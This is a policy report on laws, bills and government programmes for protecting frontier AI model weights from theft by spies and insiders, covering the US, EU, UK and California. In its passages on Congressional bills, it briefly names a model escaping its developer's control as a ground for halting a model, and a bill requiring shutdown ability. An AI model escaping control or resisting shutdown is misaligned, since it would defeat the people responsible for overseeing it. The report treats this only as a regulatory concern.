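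British data suggest that the definition of a reportable incident matters a great deal. Operators of Britain's essential services must report an incident when it significantly disrupts a service. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, obtained figures showing that operators reported 30 cybersecurity incidents under these rules in 2024. The National Cyber Security Centre recorded 89 serious incidents in its 2024 reporting year, though the two counts may not cover the same organisations. Every reportable cyberattack on healthcare in England in 2024 was ransomware, which locks up a victim's files and is hard to miss. In American figures that Ali and Hicks use for comparison, 36 per cent of attacks involved espionage.

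An AI law triggered by disruption, as the British one is, would miss the theft it was meant to prevent, because a spy can copy a file without disrupting anything. The reporting duty in RAND's proposal avoids this problem by covering unauthorised access and the removal of data, but only if the company notices the intruder.

The evidence makes it fairly likely that security mandates reduce ordinary breaches, especially at organisations that were doing very little about security. None of these studies measures whether mandates stop a foreign intelligence service.

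### Objections to mandates

Critics often complain that attackers change their methods faster than regulators rewrite rules. At one point the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years. AI companies change their systems faster than chemical plants do, so a detailed rule could soon become useless or even stop them from adopting better protections.

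Supporters of mandates can reply that the law could require a result and leave the methods to the company, but this works only if the regulator can judge the methods. A better reply is that many actual failures have involved old, well-understood measures. The contractors audited in 2019 lacked multifactor authentication, and Microsoft had left a signing key from 2016 in use. A rule that requires such basic measures goes out of date slowly. The objection is much stronger against a detailed rule for SL4, where the technology is new and the experts disagree.

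Critics also worry that companies will do only what the checklist requires. A cybersecurity expert told Mitch and colleagues that firms under rigid rules may assume they are secure once they have completed the prescribed steps. The hospital studies partly support this. But a security manager who worked under the detailed rules for classified contracts found them easier to follow because they left little room for interpretation. A checklist helps most at organisations that would otherwise do nothing, so it would help less at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already do much more than that.

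How a regulator checks compliance may matter more than how many requirements it sets. Angst and colleagues cite earlier research finding that hospitals facing active inspections were more likely to adopt quality programmes in earnest. An AI regulator could go further and have skilled people attack a company's systems. Companies might still prepare for a particular test, so the testers should vary their methods and sometimes arrive unannounced.

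The cost of compliance is harder to deal with. Many small firms, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, say that security rules keep them out of defence work. Much of the cost of security is the same whatever the company's size. A $1 billion programme would take 2 per cent of revenue at a company earning $50 billion a year, but all the revenue of a company earning $1 billion. A strict mandate could therefore protect today's leading companies from new competitors, and those companies might support it partly for that reason.

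Regulators usually set tiers of requirements so that small companies have lighter duties. This is reasonable when a small company holds less dangerous material. In AI, a company with little revenue may train a model as capable as OpenAI's, and its weights would be just as dangerous if stolen. If the law exempts such a company, thieves will know to target it. Subsidies or shared secure data centres would help small developers without lowering the standard, but taxpayers would have to pay for them.

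The government has tried rewarding electric utilities for extra security, apparently with little success. FERC lets utilities earn more from their customers in return for voluntary security investments beyond the compulsory rules. If an investment is not on an approved list, the utility must prove that the investment materially improves security. Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven't FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities* (2024) examines why the offer had not worked. A subsidy for AI security would need simpler terms, especially for companies without a large legal department.

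Mandatory security fixes can also harm the work they are meant to protect. Security Magazine reports a study in which a hospital data breach was associated with 23 to 36 more deaths a year per 10,000 heart-attack patients discharged. The researchers suggest that the fixes the government required afterwards may have worsened care. The figure does not separate the effect of the fixes from that of the breach, so it is weak evidence about either. But it is a reason to phase in changes where possible and to measure their effect on the work.

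Finally, the inspectors may know less than the people they inspect. Few auditors could tell whether an unusual chip design would leak a model's weights, and technology companies can outbid the government for the engineers who could. Supporters of a mandate point out that because frontier AI companies are few, a regulator needs a small number of excellent people rather than thousands of average ones. Hiring a small staff is more manageable, but only if Congress lets the regulator pay them competitively or borrow them from agencies like the NSA.

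## What laws and official rules require today

As of December 2026, the United States has no such regulator, and no federal law gives frontier AI companies a general duty to protect their model weights. California requires the largest developers to publish how they protect their weights and to follow what they publish. The European Union requires companies to protect their weights, and since August it has been able to fine those that don't. Congress has also told the Pentagon to write security terms for the AI it buys, but those terms bind a supplier only once they are in its contract.

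A law can require a company to secure its model weights, disclose how it secures them, or submit to an outside audit. A company with poor defences can satisfy a disclosure law by describing them accurately. An auditor needs a standard to check against. If the company wrote that standard, passing the audit shows only that it follows its own rules.

American officials also use "AI security" to mean testing models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. These tests don't protect the server that stores a model's weights from a break-in by a foreign intelligence service. Most federal activity in 2026 has been about testing.

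### Two federal rules that no longer apply

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models, provisionally those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to tell the government about "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights". The requirement set no minimum level of protection. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, according to ITPro's *The US government wants big tech to prove how secure its AI*. The proposal never took effect. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

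The reports would have given an official in December 2026 better information about how OpenAI guards its weights than a newspaper story with two unnamed sources. The reports alone would not have made any company's weights safer.

An export rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 came closer to requiring companies to secure their models. Companies needed a licence to send the unpublished weights of the largest models abroad, and the exceptions set security conditions for the foreign data centres that would hold the weights. A company that kept all its weights in the United States had no new duty. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

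### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concerns testing. It directs the NSA and other agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump pulled an earlier draft in May, partly because its review window was longer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*.

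The order's statement of policy includes protecting American intellectual property from theft, but none of its instructions requires developers to guard against theft. The section on frontier models uses the words "cybersecurity" and "insider-risk" to describe the protection a model should have when the government gets access to it, not its protection at the company.

The order also bars using that section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This limits only what agencies can do under that section, and Congress can still legislate. A law that set rules for how companies guard their weights, without requiring permission to train or release a model, would not be a licensing scheme anyway.

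The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for this testing. Semafor reports that the White House discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details. People familiar with the plan told Politico that it would cover only the most advanced American models. Lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc", according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said it was unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers and who may see it.

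Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that the framework includes terms on how companies guard their own weights. But the order gives little reason to expect any, because it called for a framework on testing and early access. Semafor's columnist argues that the secrecy hides very little, since nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. That may be true of safety tests, but it would be a poor reason to keep security terms secret, because experts have long known how to write security terms.

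The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on the developers for money, check the assessments. This could catch errors in the testing, but it would not improve the companies' own security.

The framework may not be voluntary in practice. Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, which may make other companies reluctant to refuse a request. But even if companies feel they have no choice but to take part, the framework provides for tests of their models and sets no standard for protecting them.

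On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on how they govern themselves. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Like the June order, the accord is voluntary, but it may cover security in a way that the order does not, because an auditor could examine how a company guards its weights.

### Security terms in Pentagon contracts

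The federal law that comes closest to requiring weight security is about defence procurement. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires. The Secretary must then change the department's contract rules so that suppliers have to follow the framework (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", which are the government's military, intelligence and classified networks.

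This clause covers more than the usual contract terms, which protect the government's information. Its definition of covered technology includes model weights, source code, training data and details of how the system was developed. If the Pentagon buys the same model a company sells to other customers, the clause could protect the commercial weights and some of the know-how behind them. It would apply to the developer and to cloud providers that host the model under a defence contract. It would not protect a model the Pentagon never acquires, such as one a developer keeps for its own research.

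So far, however, the clause binds only the Pentagon. Suppliers have no new duties until the department writes the framework and puts it into contracts. Congress set no deadline for either step and asked only for a progress report within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026. It also told the Secretary to weigh the benefits of tighter security against how much it might slow AI development, so the final terms could be much milder than the wording about national security systems suggests.

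The framework is supposed to build on CMMC, the certification scheme for defence contractors. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, contractors should expect to have to comply through both that scheme and the contract rules. Building on CMMC would make use of its existing outside assessors, though few of them will have checked anything like a frontier developer's weights. CMMC is also a discouraging precedent, because it took more than six years after a critical audit to be included in contracts.

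A neighbouring clause, Section 1512, requires a security policy for the AI that the Defense Department itself uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. It is not a rule about the companies, though it is easily mistaken for one.

Because it is a contract condition, Section 1513 would place no duty on a company with no defence contracts, however valuable its model weights are to a foreign intelligence service. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. It left out Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute over military uses of Claude, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

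### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies whether or not they sell to the government. Its main duties are for developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders.

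This combines disclosure with a weak duty to secure. The law doesn't set a level of protection, so a company that promised SL2 would comply by delivering SL2. But a company that published a strong promise and then quietly broke it would be breaking the law, whereas breaking the White House commitments of 2023 was not illegal. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's exclusion of more insiders in May 2025, in what it called a minor revision, would now raise the question of what counts as material.

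The law also gives some protection to employees who report a violation, if their job is to deal with these risks. Companies may black out parts of their frameworks to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets. This is sensible, but it means the public often cannot tell whether a company has followed its framework.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small penalty for companies of this size. The hypothetical company described earlier saves $0.7 billion a year by declining a security measure, so the fine would have little effect on it. Embarrassment, or the risk that a customer's lawyers cite the violation, may deter it more.

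SB 53's reporting rules also have a gap. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. This part of the law therefore doesn't require a developer to report a spy who copies the weights and uses them quietly. The British rules on essential services have much the same gap.

SB 53 does not require an outside audit, but California passed further laws in 2026 that deal with auditing. Anthropic drew on the state's recent AI laws when it proposed a federal bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would have outside evaluators regularly review each large developer. The security benefit would depend on whether the evaluators try to break into the systems that hold the model weights or only read the company's description of them.

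New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Its main duties do not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. Companies want a federal law partly because each state could set different rules, which is also one reason so many of the bills in Congress would override state laws.

### The European Union's duty to secure

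The most direct rule is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The rule applies to American companies that offer such models in Europe, even if they store the weights in the United States. It probably doesn't cover a model that a company uses only inside its own American offices.

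The article does not define "adequate", but the Act's preamble refers to model theft and leaks and suggests securing weights, algorithms and servers. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, goes further. Signatories commit to setting a security goal that names the attackers their defences should stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state, and to adopting measures that meet it. An earlier draft named RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final version lets each company set its own goal, but it also mentions "other expected threat actors", so a company that expects foreign intelligence services to attack would find it hard to leave them out.

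The code also handles disclosure better than SB 53 does. Signatories must describe their security measures to the Commission's AI Office, and the description can include details that would be unsafe to publish. They must also report a serious breach, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning of it, even if nobody was hurt.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and order the developer to fix any problems found. The Commission chooses when to investigate rather than auditing companies routinely. It began that month by asking about companies' security practices. A company that gives misleading answers to a formal request for information can be fined for that alone.

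Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the invented company, with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. If the Commission has a 50 per cent chance of catching it, the expected fine is $0.75 billion, slightly more than the $0.7 billion it gains by declining the security measure. Under the American proposal in RAND's study, which had a cap of 2 per cent, the expected fine would have been less than the gain. But even the European fine exceeds the gain only if the Commission imposes the maximum, and it would also have to show that the protection was inadequate. Proving this against a well-resourced company would take time, especially if the dispute was about SL4 measures on which experts disagree.

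### Bills in Congress

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group behind the September letter, proposed a stricter federal approach in May 2026. CNA reports that the group wanted the government to screen frontier models for hacking and weapons abilities before release and to deny contracts to companies whose models failed. Congress would create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department. The rules would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The contract condition would help enforce the testing, but a company could pass with poorly guarded model weights.

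Several of the bills and drafts that followed have the same limitation.

| Proposal | Whom it would cover | Main duties | The company's own security |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5601 (Banks and Gillibrand) | Contractors with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that are large AI developers or use such a developer's model | Describe security measures, recertify every 90 days, report acute national security risks within 72 hours | Yes, by disclosure |
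| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Frontier developers | Independent audits, safety assessments, incident reports | Partly, through reports of cybersecurity incidents |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Developers of models that the Commerce Department would define | NSA review before release, normally 30 days and at most 60 | No, testing |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Operators of systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned them at least $500 million in a year | Keep the ability to shut the system down, report incidents within 15 days | No, control of running systems |
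| Anthropic's draft | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | Model tests, published safety plans, incident reports, outside evaluators | Possibly, depending on what evaluators examine |

S. 5601 deals most directly with theft. Under the bill, large contractors would tell the Pentagon how they vet staff, control access, secure their supply chains and protect their weights, and would have to report known or suspected espionage and theft. This would bring back much of the 2023 reporting duty as a condition of defence contracts. The bill's guidance on reducing insider threats would be voluntary (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In a letter to the Defense Secretary on 7 October, Senator Banks argued that private companies cannot deal with insider threats alone (IANS, *US senator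 warns of China threat in military AI models*). He asked for information and closer cooperation, but the letter creates no duty.

S. 5601 covers a contractor that builds its product on a large developer's model, even if the developer has no contract with the Pentagon. This could be awkward, because the contractor would have to report on how the model is protected, though it may never have held the weights. The Pentagon could learn something about a developer such as Anthropic from these reports, but only as much as the developer chose to tell the contractor.

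The American AI Security Act would make the June order's voluntary testing mandatory. Companies would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its own deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Reviewers would look for abilities that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but would not inspect the building where the model's weights are stored.

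The AI Kill Switch Act would impose the toughest fines, up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But a developer can't shut down a stolen copy of its model, so the bill would work only as long as the weights aren't stolen.

According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the model threatened serious harm in the near term. The harm would have to be foreseeable and either cost more than $1 billion or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts does not list theft of the weights as a ground, though a theft could lead to a biological or cyber attack. A judge might find it hard to call such an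 attack near-term if the only known fact was that a spy had copied the weights.

Senators were also negotiating a broader bill in September. It would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care might well cover careless protection of model weights, since theft can harm people outside the company. But if the bill did not mention security, courts would have to decide what security a careful developer provides.

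Two other proposals would produce guidance that companies would not have to follow. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* describes a bill from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly that would have the NSA identify weaknesses in advanced AI systems and advise on preventing theft and sabotage. An October bill would have NIST develop guidance on distillation attacks, Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. A House Republican bill would set up a board to investigate major cyber incidents, much like the one that examined Microsoft's email breach. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would have no power to regulate, and its findings could not make anyone liable.

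### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every Democrat supports a security bill, it needs four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Trump has opposed binding AI rules, so a bill may need enough votes to override a veto.

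Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, suggests that Congress could make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models, and he counts this among measures that might attract 70 or more Senate votes. He wants AI development to slow down, and he offers no count of senators to support that estimate. Still, weight security could plausibly appeal to both parties. S. 5601 has a sponsor from each, and members who object to regulating American companies may object less if the purpose is to stop Chinese spies. None of the proposals in the table would do what Wiblin suggests, so it would need a new bill.

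Most of the argument in Congress is about state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan, its Democratic co-author, has proposed keeping stricter state laws, but Obernolte, her Republican partner, had not agreed by the end of November. Anthropic's draft and the Senate draft would also override some state laws. California's SB 53 is the only American law in force that makes developers publish how they guard their weights, so if Congress replaced it with a federal law about testing, companies would have fewer security duties than they have now.

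Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects pressure for rules on frontier models but calls the rules' scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The annual defence bill offers a quicker route, because presidents find it hard to veto. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version for 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. In November, House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports to the bill. Lawmakers also circulated language from S. 5252, which PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th)* (2026) describes as a bill to stop foreign adversaries from extracting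 key features of closed American models. That language would address distillation more than theft of the weights.

Members of Congress have also used the defence bill to propose help with insider threats. Jackson's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would have the Pentagon tell AI contractors which jobs and systems need extra protection and how to vet and monitor staff. Contractors would not have to adopt any of this guidance.

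## Forms of government help and their record

Congress may take years to agree on a mandate, but federal agencies can already give security help to companies that want it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump told them to do more of this in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, the memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The agencies are supposed to share threat intelligence, run joint break-in exercises, help vet staff, do joint research and improve the security of data centres.

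### What government specialists can add

A private security firm learns about attackers mainly from what it sees on its customers' networks. An intelligence agency can also spy on the attackers, so it may learn of an operation before it starts. Suppose the NSA discovers that a foreign hacking unit has rented a server to receive files stolen from an AI company. If the NSA gives the company the server's address, the company's security team can search its logs for any machine that has contacted the server, disconnect that machine and trace how the intruder got in.

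However, the details of a warning can reveal how the agency got it, so the agency may share them only with people who hold a security clearance. If a cleared security chief learns at a secret briefing that spies are exploiting a particular program, he or she can't tell the uncleared engineer who has to fix it. Agencies get around this by passing on the address or the software flaw without the source. But officials need time to approve that version, and it may leave out what the company most needs to know.

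Secret warnings may also add less than expected. In 2011 the Pentagon ran a trial in which the NSA supplied data about attacks to help protect large defence contractors. A review of the trial, reported by the *Washington Post* in January 2012, counted 52 cases of malicious activity. Only two were detected using NSA data that the companies did not already have. The numbers are small and old, and those two could have been the most serious cases. But OpenAI and Anthropic, like those contractors, have capable security teams, so they will often already know what is in a generic warning.

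Government testers can imitate a state attacker more faithfully than most commercial testers can. CISA has published an account of one such test, which it ran on a civilian federal agency in 2023. Its team got in through a known, unpatched flaw in a web server and went unnoticed in that part of the network for about five months. The team could not reach the agency's Windows computers from there, so it broke into those separately by tricking employees with emails.

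An AI company might give the testers a contractor's login to start from. The company and any cloud provider whose machines hold the weights would have to consent to the test, because the NSA has no general authority to break into American companies' networks. The company would probably put some systems off limits to avoid interrupting its service, and every exclusion would make the test less realistic.

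The NSA also has a reason to hold back its best tools. If its testers used a software flaw that nobody else knew about, the company would want it fixed, and the agency could not use it against foreign targets after that. A company that passes a government test may therefore not have faced everything a foreign service would use.

Government investigators can run background checks using intelligence files that private employers are not allowed to see. With employees' consent, a company could send an agency the names of those with access to the model weights, and the agency could report any known links to a foreign intelligence service. But the agency might refuse to explain a warning. The company would then have to decide whether to remove someone based on evidence that neither it nor the employee could examine.

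Full security clearances are harder to arrange. Generally, the company must have a government sponsor and a reason to handle classified information, and the employee must be an American citizen, which rules out many AI researchers. The Department of Homeland Security sponsors some clearances for people who run critical infrastructure. This program could let a company's security chief receive classified warnings, but it would not vet everyone who works with the model weights.

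Specialists who protect embassies and military sites can advise on building layouts, search rooms for listening devices and inspect hardware for tampering. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Asianet Newsable reports that the device was plugged into a USB port behind a television and concealed in toilet paper. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that OpenAI found the recorder itself, so the case is not evidence that companies need government help to find bugs, though a professional spy would probably hide one better.

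The government can also lend its own sites. Los Alamos, a national laboratory that works on nuclear weapons, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS warns that such arrangements bring new risks. As national laboratories become harder to break into, attackers have more reason to target the companies, universities and cloud services that exchange data with them. The government might also mistake an attempt to steal commercial secrets for spying on nuclear systems. That possibility could deter some attackers, but it could also lead the government to overreact dangerously to others.

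For problems that need months of work inside a company, a secondment may suit better than advice. An NSA engineer could spend a year helping a developer design an isolated network. The Pentagon can already legally exchange staff with private firms for up to two years at a time, and its own employees must return to government work afterwards. The secondment agreement would have to settle what the engineer may report to the NSA, and how to keep one company's secrets from reaching a rival at the engineer's next posting.

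A seconded engineer has a different job from a resident inspector. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the Pentagon's contract officials, who oversee production from inside weapons plants, as a model for AI oversight. Company engineers are likely to speak more freely to someone sent to help than to someone who reports their mistakes to an authority, so one person would struggle to do both jobs.

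### American programmes and their results

The NSA set up what is now the Super Intelligence Security Center in September 2023. The centre published its first guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, with CISA, the FBI and allied agencies in April 2024. It advises organisations that run AI systems to keep the weights in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network and to harden the interfaces that give access to them. This advice is sensible but general, and the RAND report published the following month is far more detailed. The centre now has a larger role on paper. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the NSA's director is to use the centre to form the partnerships that Trump ordered in June.

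The NSA's free services for defence contractors have a longer record. Companies qualify if they have a Pentagon contract or subcontract, or hold non-public information from the department. The NSA scans their internet-facing machines for weaknesses and shares threat intelligence. It also offers protective DNS, a filter that blocks computers from looking up internet addresses on a list of known malicious ones.

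In a six-month trial, the filter examined more than 4 billion lookups and blocked millions of connections, according to 2021 guidance from the NSA and CISA. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's cybersecurity work, said in 2020 that such filtering could hamper 92 per cent of malware attacks. The trial figures show heavy use, but they don't measure how many break-ins the filter prevented, because one infected machine may try the same address thousands of times. A state attacker can also use a new address that is not on any blocklist. The service probably helps a small supplier more than it helps OpenAI, but an AI company's small suppliers often do no defence work and so do not qualify.

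The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has a similar limit, because it gives close attention only to companies that do defence work, and having a model that foreign spies want is not enough. It continuously vets around 10,000 companies that do business with the Pentagon, trains their staff and warns them of threats, according to Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*. It also works with the FBI on arrests. Anyone can use its published advice on insider threats, vetting staff and securing buildings, which an official described as "free for the taking".

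CISA has published better evidence on whether organisations act on help. In 2023 it sent 1,754 warnings to organisations whose internet-facing devices had flaws that ransomware gangs exploit. The recipients patched, protected or disconnected 852 of those devices, about 49 per cent. A frontier AI company would probably respond more often, because it has far more security staff than many of the recipients had. Still, the main weakness of voluntary help is that companies can ignore it, and about half of these devices stayed exposed despite a free, specific warning.

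In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the intelligence agencies to work with leading AI developers on protection against hackers and insiders. It also called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres and for a centre through which companies and agencies would share reports of attacks on AI. Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered agencies to do much the same work within 120 days, which suggests that progress had been slow. In December, two months after that deadline, Brianna Rosen was still calling for the government to get more involved.

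On 4 October 2026, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after the body's first meeting on 15 October, Clayton said companies and the government both "need to be wary" of espionage.

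The force has committees on reporting and response, on protecting critical infrastructure, and on law enforcement and accountability. Asianet Newsable adds that the president's science advisers will study AI risks for it. None of this work is specifically about protecting model weights, though the infrastructure committee could take that on. Geller notes that the project doesn't include CISA, which has long helped private companies. A coordinating body can make it clearer whom a company should call, but an agency still has to provide the specialists.

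### Britain's National Cyber Security Centre

Britain provides most of its help with computer security through the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), founded in 2016. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, but deals openly with companies. It publishes advice, helps victims of serious attacks and runs a free warning service. In its 2024 reporting year it sent 542 individual notifications to organisations about incidents affecting them, up from 258 the year before. The increase could reflect more attacks, better detection or both.

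Through its Industry 100 scheme, the NCSC also brings in specialists from private companies part-time while their employers keep paying them. This costs the government little and lets company staff learn how government analysts work. An engineer from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could take part without leaving the company for a year, but a few days a month would not be enough to redesign a network.

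A separate part of MI5, the domestic security service, advises companies on buildings and staff. At Stanford University in 2023, MI5's head and four allied intelligence chiefs also publicly warned technology executives about theft by states, as Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?* recounts. Such a warning reaches everyone with little effort, but it gives a security team nothing to look for in its logs.

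### Complaints that information flows one way

Military investigators say they are helping American companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives say the help is often one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*). Investigators may have to withhold information to protect a source or to watch a suspect without alerting anyone at the company. The company has then spent staff time answering questions, and may have exposed its own failures, without learning whether the spy it reported has also targeted its competitors.

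Systems for sharing information about cyberattacks can be fragile. The Homeland Security inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators of cyberattacks shared through an automated federal system had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. Companies can't rely on a system that depends so heavily on one contributor, even if they faithfully share their own information.

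The government wants something else from AI companies, namely access to their models, which may make the exchange more lopsided. Government Executive (2026) reports that the June memorandum calls for "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies so that national security staff can get the best models faster. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Commerce centre had completed more than 40 model evaluations by May, some on unreleased models. This work may well be useful, but the government learns about the models from it, while the companies learn little about who is trying to steal them.

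The government sometimes tells a company things that the company could not learn on its own. On 12 November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia after reports about his relationship with a customer's executive. American officials suspect the executive of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia has said it has no reason to believe that secrets were compromised. Eleven days later the board reinstated Huang, citing guidance from senior levels of the government that his return posed no risk to national security, according to Albeu. The board could examine Nvidia's own records, but it depended on officials for any judgement based on secret surveillance.

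### Google and the NSA after the 2010 disclosure

The best-known case of an American technology company turning to the NSA is Google's in 2010, though it is poorly documented. In January of that year, Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its network and stolen intellectual property. The following month, the *Washington Post* reported that Google and the NSA were finalising an agreement for the agency to help analyse the attack and improve Google's defences. The newspaper's sources said the agreement would not let the NSA see users' searches or email.

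The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, asked the NSA for records of its relationship with Google. The agency refused to confirm or deny that any existed, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2012. Emails released in 2014 show that Google took part in a wider security partnership between the government and technology companies. In 2012 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, invited Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, to a classified briefing on threats to mobile devices, but Schmidt replied that he could not attend. Alexander also described earlier joint work on a weakness in the software that starts a computer.

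These records show that a large technology company and the NSA could discuss classified threats without a law compelling either of them. They do not show what the agency contributed after the 2010 disclosure. Google later rebuilt its login system in ways that the Cyber Safety Review Board praised, but outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA's advice contributed. Google also sought help after the theft, and a frontier AI company that waited that long would already have lost its weights. The secrecy of such arrangements also feeds a distrust of the NSA that may deter other companies.

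### Whether the government has experts to spare

The companies are hiring many of the people who could help them. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives figures from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI's hiring rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Together, the three companies hired 71 people in less than a year, though some may not have come from the government.

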